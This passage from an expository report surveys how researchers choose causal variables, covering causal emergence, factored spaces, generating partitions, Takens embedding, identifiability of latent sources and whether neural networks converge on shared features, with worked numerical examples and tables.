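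Woodward thinks the criteria for choosing variables depend on the goal of finding causal explanations, but once researchers adopt that goal, the system determines which variables meet the criteria. He therefore does not think causation is a matter of taste. For example, the physics of gases explains why pressure stays stable long enough for people to measure and control it, and why most other functions of the molecules' positions and speeds do not.

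The criteria correctly favor HDL and LDL over total cholesterol, because each has a definite effect on heart disease and the total does not. Using several criteria also guards against the worst results of relying on simplicity alone, but the criteria can conflict. Coarse variables often cover more cases and are easier to measure, while fine ones have more definite effects, and there is no formula for weighing these advantages against each other.

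Sometimes no criterion based only on the system can favour one set of causal variables over another. Suppose there are two independent switches, each up or down, and a variable called "mismatch" that records whether they differ. Mismatch and switch 1 together describe the system fully, and so do mismatch and switch 2. Changing mismatch alone means flipping switch 2 in the first description and switch 1 in the second. Spirtes gives an example of this form. The switches play identical roles, so no such criterion could favour either description.

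### When an intervention is well defined

Experiments on a variable can disagree because the variable is a bad one or because the experiments are crude. In *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice*, Zili Dong proposes a two-part test that separates these cases. An intervention on $X$ is well defined for a study of $Y$ if:

- $X$ has a definite effect on $Y$ under an ideal intervention, which overrides the usual causes of $X$, affects $Y$ only through $X$ and is unrelated to the other causes of $Y$; and
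- researchers can work out that effect from the interventions they actually have.

An ideal intervention does not have to be feasible. Nobody can double the Moon's distance from the Earth, but we can use Newtonian mechanics to calculate what would happen to the tides.

Total cholesterol fails the first part of the test, but obesity is a harder case. The epidemiologists Hernán and Taubman argued in 2008 that obesity is a poor causal variable because reducing it through exercise would lower death rates more than reducing it through diet. Dong replies that exercise and diet may also affect mortality in ways that don't involve body fat, so the difference does not show that body fat itself has an indefinite effect. If researchers can measure those other effects, they may be able to subtract them.

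This is a good reason not to give up on a variable just because experiments disagree. But the test cannot settle whether to use the particles' positions or the mixtures. Dong notes that an ideal intervention is defined relative to a set of variables already chosen, and the standard framework has no procedure for checking that choice. Dong recommends asking whether to use a variable in a particular kind of study, rather than whether it is a cause in general.

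### Detecting a bad variable from the data

When a variable combines distinct causes, the data sometimes contain evidence of it. In *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021) suppose that HDL affects one disease and LDL affects another, and that researchers record only total cholesterol and the two diseases. HDL and LDL are independent, so the diseases are too. But among people with the same total, higher HDL means lower LDL, which makes the diseases dependent. A standard algorithm would infer from this pattern that both diseases affect cholesterol, which is backwards.

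Their solution is to use independent component analysis to look for the independent sources of variation behind the measurements. The table shows which measurements each source affects.

| Source of variation | Total cholesterol | Disease 1 | Disease 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDL | Yes | Yes | No |
| LDL | Yes | No | Yes |
| Other causes of disease 1 | No | Yes | No |
| Other causes of disease 2 | No | No | Yes |

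Everything that makes total cholesterol vary also makes one disease or the other vary, so the total has no independent source of variation. Casini and colleagues prove that, given this and the pattern of dependence, the total must combine two variables with different effects, under standard assumptions about how causes and correlations are related. If the diseases really did affect cholesterol, the other causes of disease 1 would also affect the total.

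The technique requires data that are not Gaussian, because mixtures of Gaussian sources can be separated into independent parts in infinitely many ways. This example also has four sources behind three measurements, which is more than the basic versions of the technique can separate. The proof also depends on which variables researchers measure. If they record dairy consumption, which raises LDL, instead of disease 2, the total has a source of its own and they can conclude only that it is a suspect. Even a clear positive result would not identify the two variables inside the total.

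### Effective information

Another approach is to give each description a score and keep the best. In *When the Map Is Better Than the Territory*, Hoel (2016) argues that a coarse description of a system can be more informative about causes than a complete one, a theory known as causal emergence. For instance, a signal arriving at a neuron can reliably make it fire, even though random noise makes the exact movement of ions unpredictable. In *Now published my new theory of emergence*, Hoel compares this to the error correction that lets phones work over noisy channels.

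The score is called effective information. Suppose a system has $n$ states, and let $p_i$ be the probabilities of its next state after somebody sets it to state $i$. If $\bar p$ is the average of these over all $n$ states, then

$$EI = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(p_i).$$

This is the mutual information between the state somebody sets and the state that follows, when every state is equally likely to be set.

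Suppose a bird lives in one of two cages and never changes cage. The large cage has seven perches, and every minute the bird picks one of the seven at random. The small cage has a single perch, where the bird stays put. With eight states, $\bar p$ gives each perch a probability of 1/8, so its entropy is 3 bits. The next perch has an entropy of $\log_2 7 = 2.81$ bits in the large cage and 0 in the small one. The score is therefore

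$$3 - \tfrac{7}{8} \times 2.81 = 0.54 \text{ bits}.$$

A description that records only the cage has two states, and each state always leads to itself, so the description scores 1 bit. By this measure, it has nearly twice as much causal information as the full description.

The next calculation is original to this report and does not come from Hoel's papers. Suppose an observer marks seven spots along the small cage's perch and finds that the bird shuffles among them at random. The bird behaves as before, but the full description now has 14 states. Its score is $\log_2 14 - \log_2 7 = 1$ bit, so the summary no longer has an advantage. The table gives the scores for other numbers of spots.

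| Spots in the small cage | States in full description | Score of full description | Score of summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.54 bits | 1 bit |
| 3 | 10 | 0.88 bits | 1 bit |
| 7 | 14 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 49 | 56 | 0.54 bits | 1 bit |

In every row, one can predict only which cage the bird will be in next from its current spot. The score changes because setting each state equally often puts the bird in the small cage an eighth of the time in the first row and half the time in the third. With the summary, the same procedure always puts it there half the time. If an experimenter put the bird in each cage half the time under both descriptions, both would score 1 bit. A summary cannot score higher than the full description when both use the same mix of interventions, because merging states cannot create information.

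Hoel gives all states equal weight, instead of weighting them by observed frequency, so that states that were never observed still count. For example, a component that copies its own state might have stayed at 1 throughout the observations, and we can tell that its state makes a difference only if we also consider 0. This is a good reason to include every state, but it doesn't justify equal weights, because those depend on how finely the states are divided.

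Switching to another measure may not remove the dependence on how states are listed. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) reports that Comolatti and Hoel found causal emergence with many other measures of causation, from fields including philosophy and genetics. Their result answers the objection that effective information is an odd measure, but any measure that weights the listed states equally will depend on the list. *Emergence* (2025) describes a study that used effective information to analyse protein networks from more than 1,800 species. The scores in that study could depend on whether a database lists variants of a protein separately.

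### The criticism and the 2025 revision

In *Causal Emergence*, Eberhardt and Lee (2022) object that interventions on the macro-variables in Hoel's theory are seriously ambiguous, as interventions on total cholesterol are. They also object that dropping a variable from the model and merging states can give different results depending on which is done first.

The cholesterol figures illustrate the second objection. Suppose a drug always gives patients high HDL and low LDL, which carries a 10% risk of heart disease. If an analyst drops cholesterol from the model, the model still gives a 10% risk for patients who take the drug. But if the analyst first merges this state with the other medium-total state, weighting the two equally, the merged state has a risk of 45%. Dropping cholesterol then leaves a model that incorrectly gives a 45% risk for patients who take the drug.

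In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) acknowledges that some researchers have criticised the equal weights. The revised theory starts from sufficiency (how reliably a cause produces its effect) and necessity (how rarely the effect occurs without the cause). It counts the contribution of every scale that improves on the one below, whereas the original theory picked a single best scale. It also discards summaries that behave inconsistently with the fine states beneath them, which should exclude some of the ambiguous macro-variables.

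However, the revision still weights the states of each scale equally. One version of the new score equals effective information divided by $\log_2 n$. For the bird, the summary scores 1, the eight-state description 0.18 and the 14-state one 0.26. So the summary still scores highest after the observer marks the seven spots, but the margin depends on what the observer records. With a million random spots in each cage, the full description would score only 0.05. An observer could make the cages look responsible for nearly everything just by recording more irrelevant detail.

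### Fine and coarse variables in one model

Hoel compares scales one at a time. *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) explains why it is difficult to put them in the same causal graph. Suppose a thermometer shows the average temperature of three rooms, plus some noise. Once we know the average, learning the separate room temperatures doesn't help us predict the reading, and neither does learning the average once we know the room temperatures. By the standard rule for finding independence in a causal graph, any graph that captured both facts would also make the reading independent of both the average and the room temperatures, which is false.

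Their alternative begins with a set of independent factors instead of a graph. Each possible state of the system is a combination of one value from each factor. Every variable, fine or coarse, is a function of the factors. The *history* of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories share no factors, and one variable comes before another if its history is only part of the other's.

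For the river, the factors are the flow at the dam and the inflow from the streams (rounded, because the theory requires a finite number of states).

| Variable | History |
|---|---|
| Flow at the dam, $A$ | Dam |
| Flow at the town, $B$ | Dam and streams |
| Difference, $B - A$ | Streams |

The flow at the dam comes before the flow at the town and is structurally independent of the difference. The analysts drew these two facts as rival graphs, but here both hold in a single model.

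Learning something about the system can enlarge a history. If two coins are independent, the history of each is that coin alone. But if we learn that they landed the same way up, each coin's result determines the other's, so the history of each then includes both.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that two variables are structurally independent exactly when they are statistically independent for every choice of probabilities that keeps the factors independent. Any causal graph over variables with finitely many values can be converted into a factored space with the same independences, in which causes come before their effects. The reverse is not always possible, so factored spaces can describe more systems than graphs. The definitions cover independence and order but not the effects of interventions.

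The theory also assumes that the factors are independent, and someone still has to find them. Any distribution fits a trivial model with a single factor, in which no two non-constant variables are structurally independent, but it may fit many other models too. For example, suppose the factors are two fair coins, and "mismatch" is whether they differ. The second coin then comes before mismatch, because mismatch depends on both coins. But the first coin and mismatch are independent too, so a model with those two as the factors also fits the data perfectly, and in that model mismatch comes before the second coin.

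An unfair coin can reveal which model is right. If the second coin lands heads 60% of the time, the coins differ on 40% of throws when the first shows heads and on 60% when it shows tails. Whether the coins match then depends on the first coin, so only the model with the two coins as factors still fits.

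## Mathematical properties that survive a change of variables

An analyst who describes two particles by their positions and one who uses mixtures of those positions draw different causal graphs, but both need two numbers to describe the system, and both predict the same outcome for any fully specified action. No informative property survives every change of variables, because an analyst can always coarsen the data until only a constant is left. Each invariant therefore holds only for a particular set of changes, which has to be stated with it.

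### Relabelling within a part

The mutual information between two parts survives any reversible relabelling inside a part. The proof is short. Entropy depends only on the probabilities of the values and not on their names. If $f$ is reversible, each value of $A$ corresponds to exactly one value of $f(A)$, with the same probability, so $H(f(A)) = H(A)$. Each combination of $A$ and $B$ likewise corresponds to one combination of $f(A)$ and $B$, so the joint entropy is also unchanged. Therefore

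$$I(f(A);B) = H(f(A)) + H(B) - H(f(A),B) = I(A;B).$$

The entropy of a continuous measurement depends on its units. Switching $A$ from metres to half-metres adds one bit to both the entropy of $A$ and the joint entropy, so the changes cancel when one is subtracted from the other.

The proof fails if the new variable depends on both parts, because that variable's entropy can change while the joint entropy stays the same. This is why replacing "rain in the valley" with "the stations disagree" removed all the shared information from the rain log. Regrouping the variables can also change the mutual information, as it did for the three sensors and two lamps. Both limits also apply to natural latents.

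### Moving the cuts

Some properties of a changing system do not depend on which division is used, as long as it is good enough. A simple example of such a system is the doubling map, which doubles a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. Applying it repeatedly, starting from 0.3, gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and so on.

Suppose an observer receives one symbol per step, indicating only which part of the interval contains $x$. If every starting point is equally likely, we can calculate how many bits each new symbol adds to the earlier ones.

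| What the symbol records | New bits per step | Do the symbols identify the starting point? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether $x$ is below 1/2 | 1 | Yes |
| Which quarter $x$ is in | 1 | Yes |
| Whether $x$ is below 1/4 | 0.70 | No |
| Whether $x$ is between 1/4 and 3/4 | 1 | No |

With a cut at 1/2, the symbols are the binary digits of the starting point, and each digit is like a fair coin flip. With four equal cells, each symbol gives two digits, but one repeats a digit from the previous symbol, so only one is new.

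A cut at 1/4 records only whether the next two binary digits are both 0. This happens a quarter of the time, so each symbol carries at most 0.81 bits, and the dependence between successive symbols reduces this to about 0.70. If *a* stands for numbers below 1/4 and *b* for the rest, the digits 0010100 and 0011100 both give *abbbba*, so the middle digit cannot be recovered.

The last code records whether the next two digits differ. These differences are also like fair coin flips, so the code gives a full bit per step. But swapping every 0 and 1 in the digits leaves the code unchanged, so it cannot distinguish $x$ from $1 - x$. One extra bit at the start would resolve the ambiguity, but leaving it out does not lower the rate because the sequence is endless.

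*Complexity Characterization of Dynamical Systems Through Predictability* defines a partition as generating if every infinite sequence of symbols corresponds to a single starting point. The first two codes meet this condition, apart from a few boundary cases with zero probability. Lecture notes from the University of Manchester define the entropy of a map as the upper limit of the rates that different partitions give. By the Kolmogorov–Sinai theorem, every generating partition reaches this limit. Every generating partition of the doubling map therefore gives the map's entropy, 1 bit per step.

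But someone has to find a generating partition, and *Complexity Characterization of Dynamical Systems Through Predictability* notes that nobody knows how to construct one except in very simple cases. Choosing the partition with the highest rate is not enough, because the last code in the table also reaches the maximum. *Estimating good discrete partitions from observed data* warns that this strategy can select a partition that is useless for data analysis. It suggests checking instead whether points with similar symbol sequences are close together in the original data. The last code fails this test because 0.3 and 0.7 have the same sequence.

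A very small change can repair such a partition. *On processes which cannot be distinguished by finitary observation* proves that, with enough cells, there are generating partitions arbitrarily close to any partition of maximal entropy. For example, we could change the last code to give numbers below 0.001 a third symbol. Almost every sequence eventually enters that range, and its mirror image is then above 0.999, so the two get different symbols.

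Entropy also survives any reversible recoding that preserves how the system changes from step to step, as the University of Manchester's *Entropy as an Isomorphism Invariant* explains. But systems with the same entropy can look very different. A fair four-sided die and a five-sided die with probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/8, 1/8 and 1/8 both have an entropy of 2 bits per roll. Donald Ornstein proved in 1970 that two such processes are equivalent if their entropies are equal, so a code that can look along the whole sequence of rolls can reversibly turn one into the other.

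### What a misplaced cut does

Experimenters often use a threshold to turn measurements into symbols, for example by writing 0 when a turbulent fluid is cooler than a chosen temperature and 1 when it is warmer. Bollt, Stanford and colleagues (2000), in *Validity of threshold-crossing analysis of symbolic dynamics from chaotic time series*, studied what happens when the threshold is misplaced. Their main example is the tent map, which doubles $x$ if it is below 1/2 and otherwise doubles $1 - x$. A threshold at 1/2 is generating. They tried 1,024 thresholds and measured the topological entropy for each, which is the rate at which the number of possible symbol sequences grows with their length.

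The entropy is 1 bit per step when the cut is at 1/2 and zero when it is at either end. As the cut moves from 1/2 toward either end, the entropy falls and rises many times. Sequences that disappear as the cut moves can reappear later. The table shows this for the sequence *abbba*, where *a* means below the cut and *b* above it.

| Cut | Symbols from a start at 0.36 | Symbols from a start at 0.135 | Is *abbba* possible from any start? |
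|---|---|---|---|
| 3/8 | abbba | aabba | Yes |
| 5/16 | bbbba | aabba | No |
| 1/4 | bbbba | abbba | Yes |

Bollt and colleagues found similar rises and falls in a two-dimensional map and in measurements of a chemical reaction. An analyst therefore cannot assume that a slightly better threshold gives a slightly better estimate, or that two thresholds with similar results are both nearly right. *Memorial for Dr. Erik Bollt* (2026) describes a more careful method that approximates the generating partition from a chaotic system's repeating cycles. The method uses short cycles to find the partition's coarse features and longer cycles to refine them.

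### Changing the sensor

An analyst may also be able to swap one sensor for another. Suppose a sensor reads the position of a regularly swinging pendulum as $\cos\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the pendulum's place in its cycle. A reading of 0.5 could mean 60° or 300°, because the pendulum passes the same point in both directions. A second reading from a quarter of a cycle earlier equals $\sin\varphi$, which is 0.87 for 60° and −0.87 for 300°, so the two readings together identify the state.

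If we plot each reading of a sine wave against the reading a quarter of a cycle earlier, the points trace a circle. With a delay of an eighth of a cycle, they trace an ellipse. The delay changes the shape, but the system still passes through the same states in the same order and takes the same time to return to where it started.

Floris Takens proved in 1981 that this works for chaotic systems too. If the possible states form a smooth space of $d$ dimensions, then for almost any combination of system and smooth sensor, the $2d + 1$ readings

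$$\big(y(t),\ y(t-\tau),\ \dots,\ y(t-2d\tau)\big)$$

identify the state. The number $2d + 1$ leaves enough room for the reconstruction to avoid crossing itself. Two curves in a plane often cross, for example, but two curves in three dimensions generally miss each other.

The reconstructed motion is a smooth, reversible distortion of the real motion. Analysts with different sensors can therefore agree on the number of dimensions, the number of resting states and repeating cycles, and how quickly nearby states move apart. They may still disagree about distances, shapes and which variables are basic.

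"Almost any" leaves room for exceptions, and some of them are natural sensors. The Lorenz system is a simplified model of a fluid heated from below:

$$\dot x = 10(y - x), \qquad \dot y = x(28 - z) - y, \qquad \dot z = xy - \tfrac{8}{3}z.$$

Reversing the signs of $x$ and $y$ reverses both sides of the first two equations and leaves the third unchanged. Trajectories that start at $(x, y, z)$ and $(-x, -y, z)$ therefore have the same $z$ at all times, and no number of delayed readings of $z$ can distinguish them. The system has three resting states, one at the origin and two at $z = 27$, where $x$ and $y$ are both 8.49 or both −8.49. An analyst with only $z$ would count two resting states, because the two at $z = 27$ would look the same.

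A sensor that measured $z$ plus a little of $x$ would satisfy the theorem, but only because the theorem assumes perfect readings. Noise could easily hide the small contribution from $x$. A sensor can also miss part of a system altogether. A gauge at the dam, however long it runs, gives no information about the streams that join the river downstream.

### How many variables, and which ones

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, tried to find a system's variables from video alone. Each frame contained 49,152 numbers, although two numbers are enough to describe a swinging pendulum. They trained a network to compress two consecutive frames into a much shorter vector and predict the next two frames from it.

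They then estimated how many dimensions the vectors really occupied by measuring how the number of points within a small distance $r$ of a given point grows with $r$. This number grows in proportion to $r$ on a line, $r^2$ on a surface, and $r^d$ in $d$ dimensions. They then trained a second network to compress the vectors into that many variables.

The method found four variables for a rigid double pendulum and six for an elastic one, both of which are correct. The researchers had rounded the estimates to the nearest even number because positions and velocities come in pairs. Without that knowledge of physics, they would have rounded the raw estimate for a double pendulum, 4.7, to five (Columbia Engineering, 2022). The method also found eight variables for a lava lamp and 24 for a fire, but nobody knows the correct numbers.

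According to Columbia Engineering, the program found the same number of variables each time the researchers restarted it, but the variables themselves changed. In one set of four for the double pendulum, two loosely matched the angles of the arms, and the researchers could not match the other two to any familiar quantity. The variables still contained much of the relevant information, since another network could estimate each arm's angle from them with an error of about 10°.

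Takens's theorem would lead us to expect this, because a smooth distortion preserves the number of dimensions but not the axes. Some pairs of variables, though, leave some states indistinguishable, as $z$ does in the Lorenz system. Chen and colleagues suggest kinetic and potential energy as an alternative pair for a pendulum, but neither energy depends on whether the pendulum is to the left or the right, or on which way it is swinging.

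*Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) describes a later method that also looks for variables that change smoothly over time. This requirement narrows the choice, but many sets of variables still meet it, because any smooth, reversible mixture of smooth variables is also smooth.

### States defined by what they predict

The theory of computational mechanics avoids choosing axes by defining states through their predictions. Two histories belong to the same *causal state* if they give the same probabilities for all future observations. The name is a little misleading, because the definition involves only prediction. Chalupka and colleagues define causal macro-variables with a similar rule that uses interventions.

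Suppose wet days in a town always come in pairs. After each dry day or completed pair, a coin flip decides whether the next day is dry or starts another pair. No fixed number of past days is always enough to predict tomorrow, because the forecast depends on whether the number of wet days since the last dry one is odd or even, and a wet run can be any length. If the number is odd, tomorrow will be wet; if it is even, the chance of rain is one half. All histories therefore fall into two causal states, which together have an entropy of 0.92 bits.

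In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore explain that causal states are the coarsest partition of histories that loses no predictive information. Every other partition that predicts equally well is a finer version of this one, apart from cases with zero probability. Observers who record the same quantity must therefore find the same states, though they may label them differently.

Shalizi and Moore apply this to a long-running dispute in physics about whether quantities such as temperature and pressure are facts about a system or reflect what people happen to measure. They argue that both are true, because people choose what to observe and the system's behaviour then determines the best states for predicting those observations.

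The causal states may be finer or coarser than the original observations. A magnet's response to a magnetic field depends on the fields applied to it earlier, but an observer who also measures its current magnetisation can ignore that history. In some liquid crystals, the rod-shaped molecules are the same at both ends, so it makes no difference which end points up, even if an instrument records it.

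Even when the states are unique, more than one set of variables may describe them. If an observer has measured the pressure and volume of an ideal gas, either its temperature or its number of molecules will complete the description. An observer with different instruments will generally find different causal states.

Shalizi and Moore also suggest comparing coarse and fine descriptions by the share of each description's information that helps to predict its future. For a cubic centimetre of argon, the internal energy has 33.3 bits of entropy, of which 28.9 bits (87%) help to predict its value a millisecond later. The full state of the molecules has about $6.6 \times 10^{20}$ bits, of which only half help to predict the state a nanosecond later. This difference helps to explain why thermodynamics is useful, but the score is not enough on its own to choose a description, because a quantity that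 never changes would score 100%.

### Changing how we coarsen

Shalizi and Moore say they cannot explain why a variable like temperature is useful in systems made of very different parts. Physicists do have an explanation, called universality, for some large-scale properties.

In a random walk with steps determined by coin flips, the typical distance from the start grows as the square root of the number of steps. Treating every ten steps as one longer step changes the step size but keeps the exponent of 1/2. The exponent also stays the same if die rolls replace the coin flips, as long as the average step is zero.

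Magnets have similar exponents near the critical temperature at which they lose their magnetism. In a simple model, each atom on a grid points up or down, and neighbours tend to align. As the temperature $T$ approaches the critical temperature $T_c$, the typical size of the aligned patches grows as

$$\xi \propto |T - T_c|^{-\nu},$$

where $\nu$ is a critical exponent. Suppose a coarsening scheme makes the grid $b$ times coarser, so that each patch spans $b$ times fewer grid steps. If the scheme also multiplies small distances from the critical point by $\lambda$, then $\lambda^{-\nu} = 1/b$, and so

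$$\nu = \frac{\ln b}{\ln \lambda}.$$

The size of a patch is a property of the magnet, so every exact scheme that keeps the relevant information must give the same $\nu$.

An approximate method developed by Alexander Migdal and Leo Kadanoff in the 1970s shows what a change of variables alters and what it preserves. Let $K$ be the strength of the link between neighbouring atoms divided by the temperature. To double the grid spacing, the method merges neighbouring links, which doubles $K$, and removes the atoms between the remaining ones, which changes $K$ to $\frac{1}{2}\ln\cosh 2K$. Either step can come first.

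| Scheme for a two-dimensional grid | New value of $K$ | Critical value of $K$ | $\lambda$ | $\nu$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge links, then remove atoms | $\frac{1}{2}\ln\cosh 4K$ | 0.305 | 1.68 | 1.34 |
| Remove atoms, then merge links | $\ln\cosh 2K$ | 0.609 | 1.68 | 1.34 |
| Exact solution | – | 0.441 | 2 | 1 |

Reversing the order doubles the critical value of $K$ but doesn't change the exponent. The exponent is still wrong, because merging links is only an approximation. So two coarsening schemes may agree only because they share the same error.

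Universality also applies across materials. Near their critical points, ordinary fluids and magnets with one preferred axis both have a $\nu$ of about 0.63 in three dimensions, although their atoms interact differently. For systems with short-range interactions, the exponents depend mainly on the number of dimensions and the symmetry of the quantity that becomes ordered. A coarsening scheme has to preserve that symmetry. A scheme that recorded how well aligned each block of atoms was, but not whether the block pointed up or down, would lose the exponent for the magnetisation.

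This is the strongest case of a property surviving real loss of information. But it covers only a few numbers that describe behaviour at large scales, and most data do not come from systems near a critical point.

### Why independence does not identify the variables

None of these invariants identifies individual variables. Separate causes are often independent, so a natural proposal is to look for variables that are independent of each other. This recovers the sources of a linear mixture if they are not Gaussian, but it fails for nonlinear mixtures whatever the sources' distribution.

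*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) traces the basic construction for turning dependent variables into independent ones to Georges Darmois in 1952. Suppose an analyst records a river's flow each day at a dam and at a town. The analyst can rank each day's flow at the town among days with the same flow at the dam. A rank of 0.7 means that the town's flow is higher than on 70% of those days. Ranks are spread evenly from 0 to 1 whatever the flow at the dam, so the rank is independent of that flow. The analyst could instead rank the flow at the dam among days with the same flow at the town. Either way, the flow at one place and the rank at the other are independent and together fully describe the data. Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalised the construction in 1999.

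A change of variables can leave the distribution of the hidden sources exactly the same. *Kinks vs. Smoothness* (Manring and Huang, 2026) describes a method that converts each independent source to a Gaussian variable, rotates the Gaussian variables, and converts them back. For example, if two sources are evenly spread between 0 and 1 and the rotation is 45°, the two new variables are also independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1.

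| Original sources | As Gaussian values | After rotation | New sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| 0.50, 0.84 | 0, 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | 0.24, 0.76 |

The new sources are also independent and evenly spread, and they can explain the same data equally well. But changing only the second original source changes both new ones.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that any set of independent sources with a probability density has infinitely many such transformations. The researchers also trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images whose true sources they knew, such as the shape, size and position of an object. They used six training methods, all meant to give each source its own variable.

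The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the sources. The method and the strength of its main setting together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. The researchers found no reliable way to recognise the good models without knowing the true sources. Settings that worked well on one dataset and measure did at least as well as a random choice only 55% of the time on a different dataset and measure.

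Locatello and colleagues prove that no method works for all data without assumptions about the data's structure. They leave open whether the task is possible on real data, which may have structure that a suitable method could use.

*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) distinguishes the goal of getting the same representation every time, up to some simple transformation, from the goal of recovering the variables that generated the data. A method can achieve the first without the second. The video variables that Chen and colleagues found do not meet even the first goal, unless any smooth distortion counts as a simple transformation.

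### What extra data can restore

When the sources' variances change over time, the data can rule out rotated versions of the sources, because only the original sources stay independent throughout. Suppose two independent Gaussian sources both have a variance of 1, and an analyst rotates them by 45°. The rotated variables are independent too. But if the first source's variance doubles in January, the rotated variables have a correlation of 0.33 that month. If the first source's variance returns to 1 in February and the second's doubles, the correlation becomes −0.33.

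Hyvärinen and colleagues review theorems that extend this idea to nonlinear mixtures. The conditions can change with time or with any other recorded variable, such as the country a measurement comes from, as long as they change in enough different ways. A source's dependence on its own past can also help, because the true sources must be independent of one another across all time delays. Even then, the order and scale of the sources remain arbitrary. In some simple models, the analyst can recover only the square of each source.

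Another solution is to restrict how the sources mix. Manring and Huang assume that each source's distribution has a sharp kink, like the peak of the Laplace distribution, and that the mixing function is analytic, a very strong form of smoothness. Smooth mixing cannot create or remove a kink, so the kinks reveal the directions of the original sources. They prove that these assumptions identify the sources up to their order, signs and a shift. But analytic functions can closely approximate the false solutions over any bounded range, so some sources covered by the theorem cannot be identified in practice.

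Interventions help because they can change one source and leave the others alone. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) cites a 2023 result by Squires and colleagues that, for linear models, one perfect intervention on each latent variable is sufficient, and in the worst case necessary, to identify them all. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) does not assume linearity. With two latent variables, the original data and one perfect intervention on each are enough, apart from special cases. With more than two, a pair of different perfect interventions on each variable is enough, even if nobody knows which variable each one changed.

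Experiments that change several variables at once can be far more efficient. *Beyond identifiability* (2026) proves that, under its model, the number of experiments needs to grow only as the logarithm of the number of latent variables. This is probably because each variable can be recognised by the set of experiments that affect it, and ten experiments allow 1,024 different sets.

These results all rely on something beyond the original data. The intervention theorems assume that each experiment acts on certain latent variables and leaves the others alone. If an experimenter's tools instead act on mixtures of those variables, the same theorems would identify the mixtures. With some data, an analyst can separate blocks of latent variables from each other but not the variables within a block, as *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) describes.

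*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) shows that the standard scores for measuring how well a method recovers latent variables depend on hidden assumptions about the data and the model. When those assumptions fail, a method can score well without recovering the variables, or score poorly despite recovering them.

### The shortest description

Another idea is to choose the variables that give the shortest description of the data. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. This length depends on the programming language, but the invariance theorem limits the difference. For any two general-purpose languages $U$ and $V$, there is a constant $c$ such that

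$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c \quad \text{for every string } x.$$

The proof uses an interpreter for $V$ written in $U$. Adding it to any program written in $V$ gives a program that runs in $U$, and the interpreter has the same length whatever the string.

The theorem does not offer a neutral way to choose variables. The constant is fixed for a given pair of languages but has no upper limit over all pairs. For any finite dataset and any division, someone can design a language in which that division has the shortest description.

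Reversible changes of variables also make little difference to the complexity. Suppose the shortest program that prints the particles' positions has a million bits, and the instructions for converting positions to the mixtures $2P_1 + P_2$ and $P_1 + 2P_2$ take 100 bits. A program of about 1,000,100 bits can then print the mixtures, and the same argument works in reverse. Which of the two shortest programs is shorter could depend on which variables the programming language makes easier to write.

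Description length can be a reason to reject a division into variables when the division is very complicated. Specifying a random rearrangement of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 × 224 image takes about 711,000 bits, so images scrambled this way usually have longer descriptions in an ordinary language than the originals do. But a short formula converts positions into mixtures of positions, or HDL and LDL into their sum and difference. For choices like these, the constant that depends on the description language can easily be larger than any difference in description length.

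## Whether models with different input units learn the same features

No mathematical rule picks out one set of variables for all data, but separately trained networks might still learn the same ones. If models trained on pixels, on bytes and on whole words all learned the same features, the division of the input would matter little. A feature here is a property of the input that a network's internal vectors encode, such as the tense of a verb or the colour of a car.

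### Scoring how alike two networks are

Researchers can't compare two networks' vectors entry by entry, because the vectors may differ in length and nothing ties the first entry in one network to the first entry in the other. Instead, they give both networks the same $n$ inputs and check whether both place the same inputs close together. If $N_k^A(i)$ is the set of the $k$ inputs closest to input $i$ in network $A$, the mutual nearest-neighbour score is

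$$\text{score}(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}.$$

Suppose three networks each place three words on a line.

| Network | "drizzle" | "rain" | "snow" | Nearest neighbour of each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 3 | rain, drizzle, rain |
| B | 0 | 1 | 100 | rain, drizzle, rain |
| C | 0 | 2 | 3 | rain, snow, rain |

With $k = 1$, A and B score 1, and A and C score 2/3 because only the neighbour of "rain" differs between them. Unrelated networks would score $k/(n-1)$ on average, which is 1/2 here, so 2/3 is weak evidence of similarity. With $k = 2$, any two networks score 1, because each word's two neighbours are the other two words.

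A and B get a perfect score even though "snow" is 2 units from "rain" in one and 99 units in the other. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that the score does not constrain distances. Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), depends on distances. For points on a line, it equals the squared correlation, which is 0.90 for A and B and 0.86 for A and C.

Neither measure identifies individual features. Rotating all of a network's vectors together changes their entries but not the distances between them, so both scores stay the same. Two networks could therefore score 1 even if one recorded the positions of two particles and the other recorded a rotated mixture of them.

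Comparing networks with different input units also requires a unit that the networks share, usually a whole sentence or image. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) averages a language model's vectors over all tokens and uses a single summary vector for each image. Such summaries can hide differences between the parts. In the network that Beyer and colleagues ran at several patch sizes, the summary vectors stayed aligned across patch sizes even in the middle layers, where the vectors for image areas diverged.

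### The case for convergence

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that networks trained on different data and for different goals are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on many tasks were more alike than the weaker ones. The researchers also gave images to vision models and the matching captions to language models. Better language models matched the vision models more closely in which items they placed near each other, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

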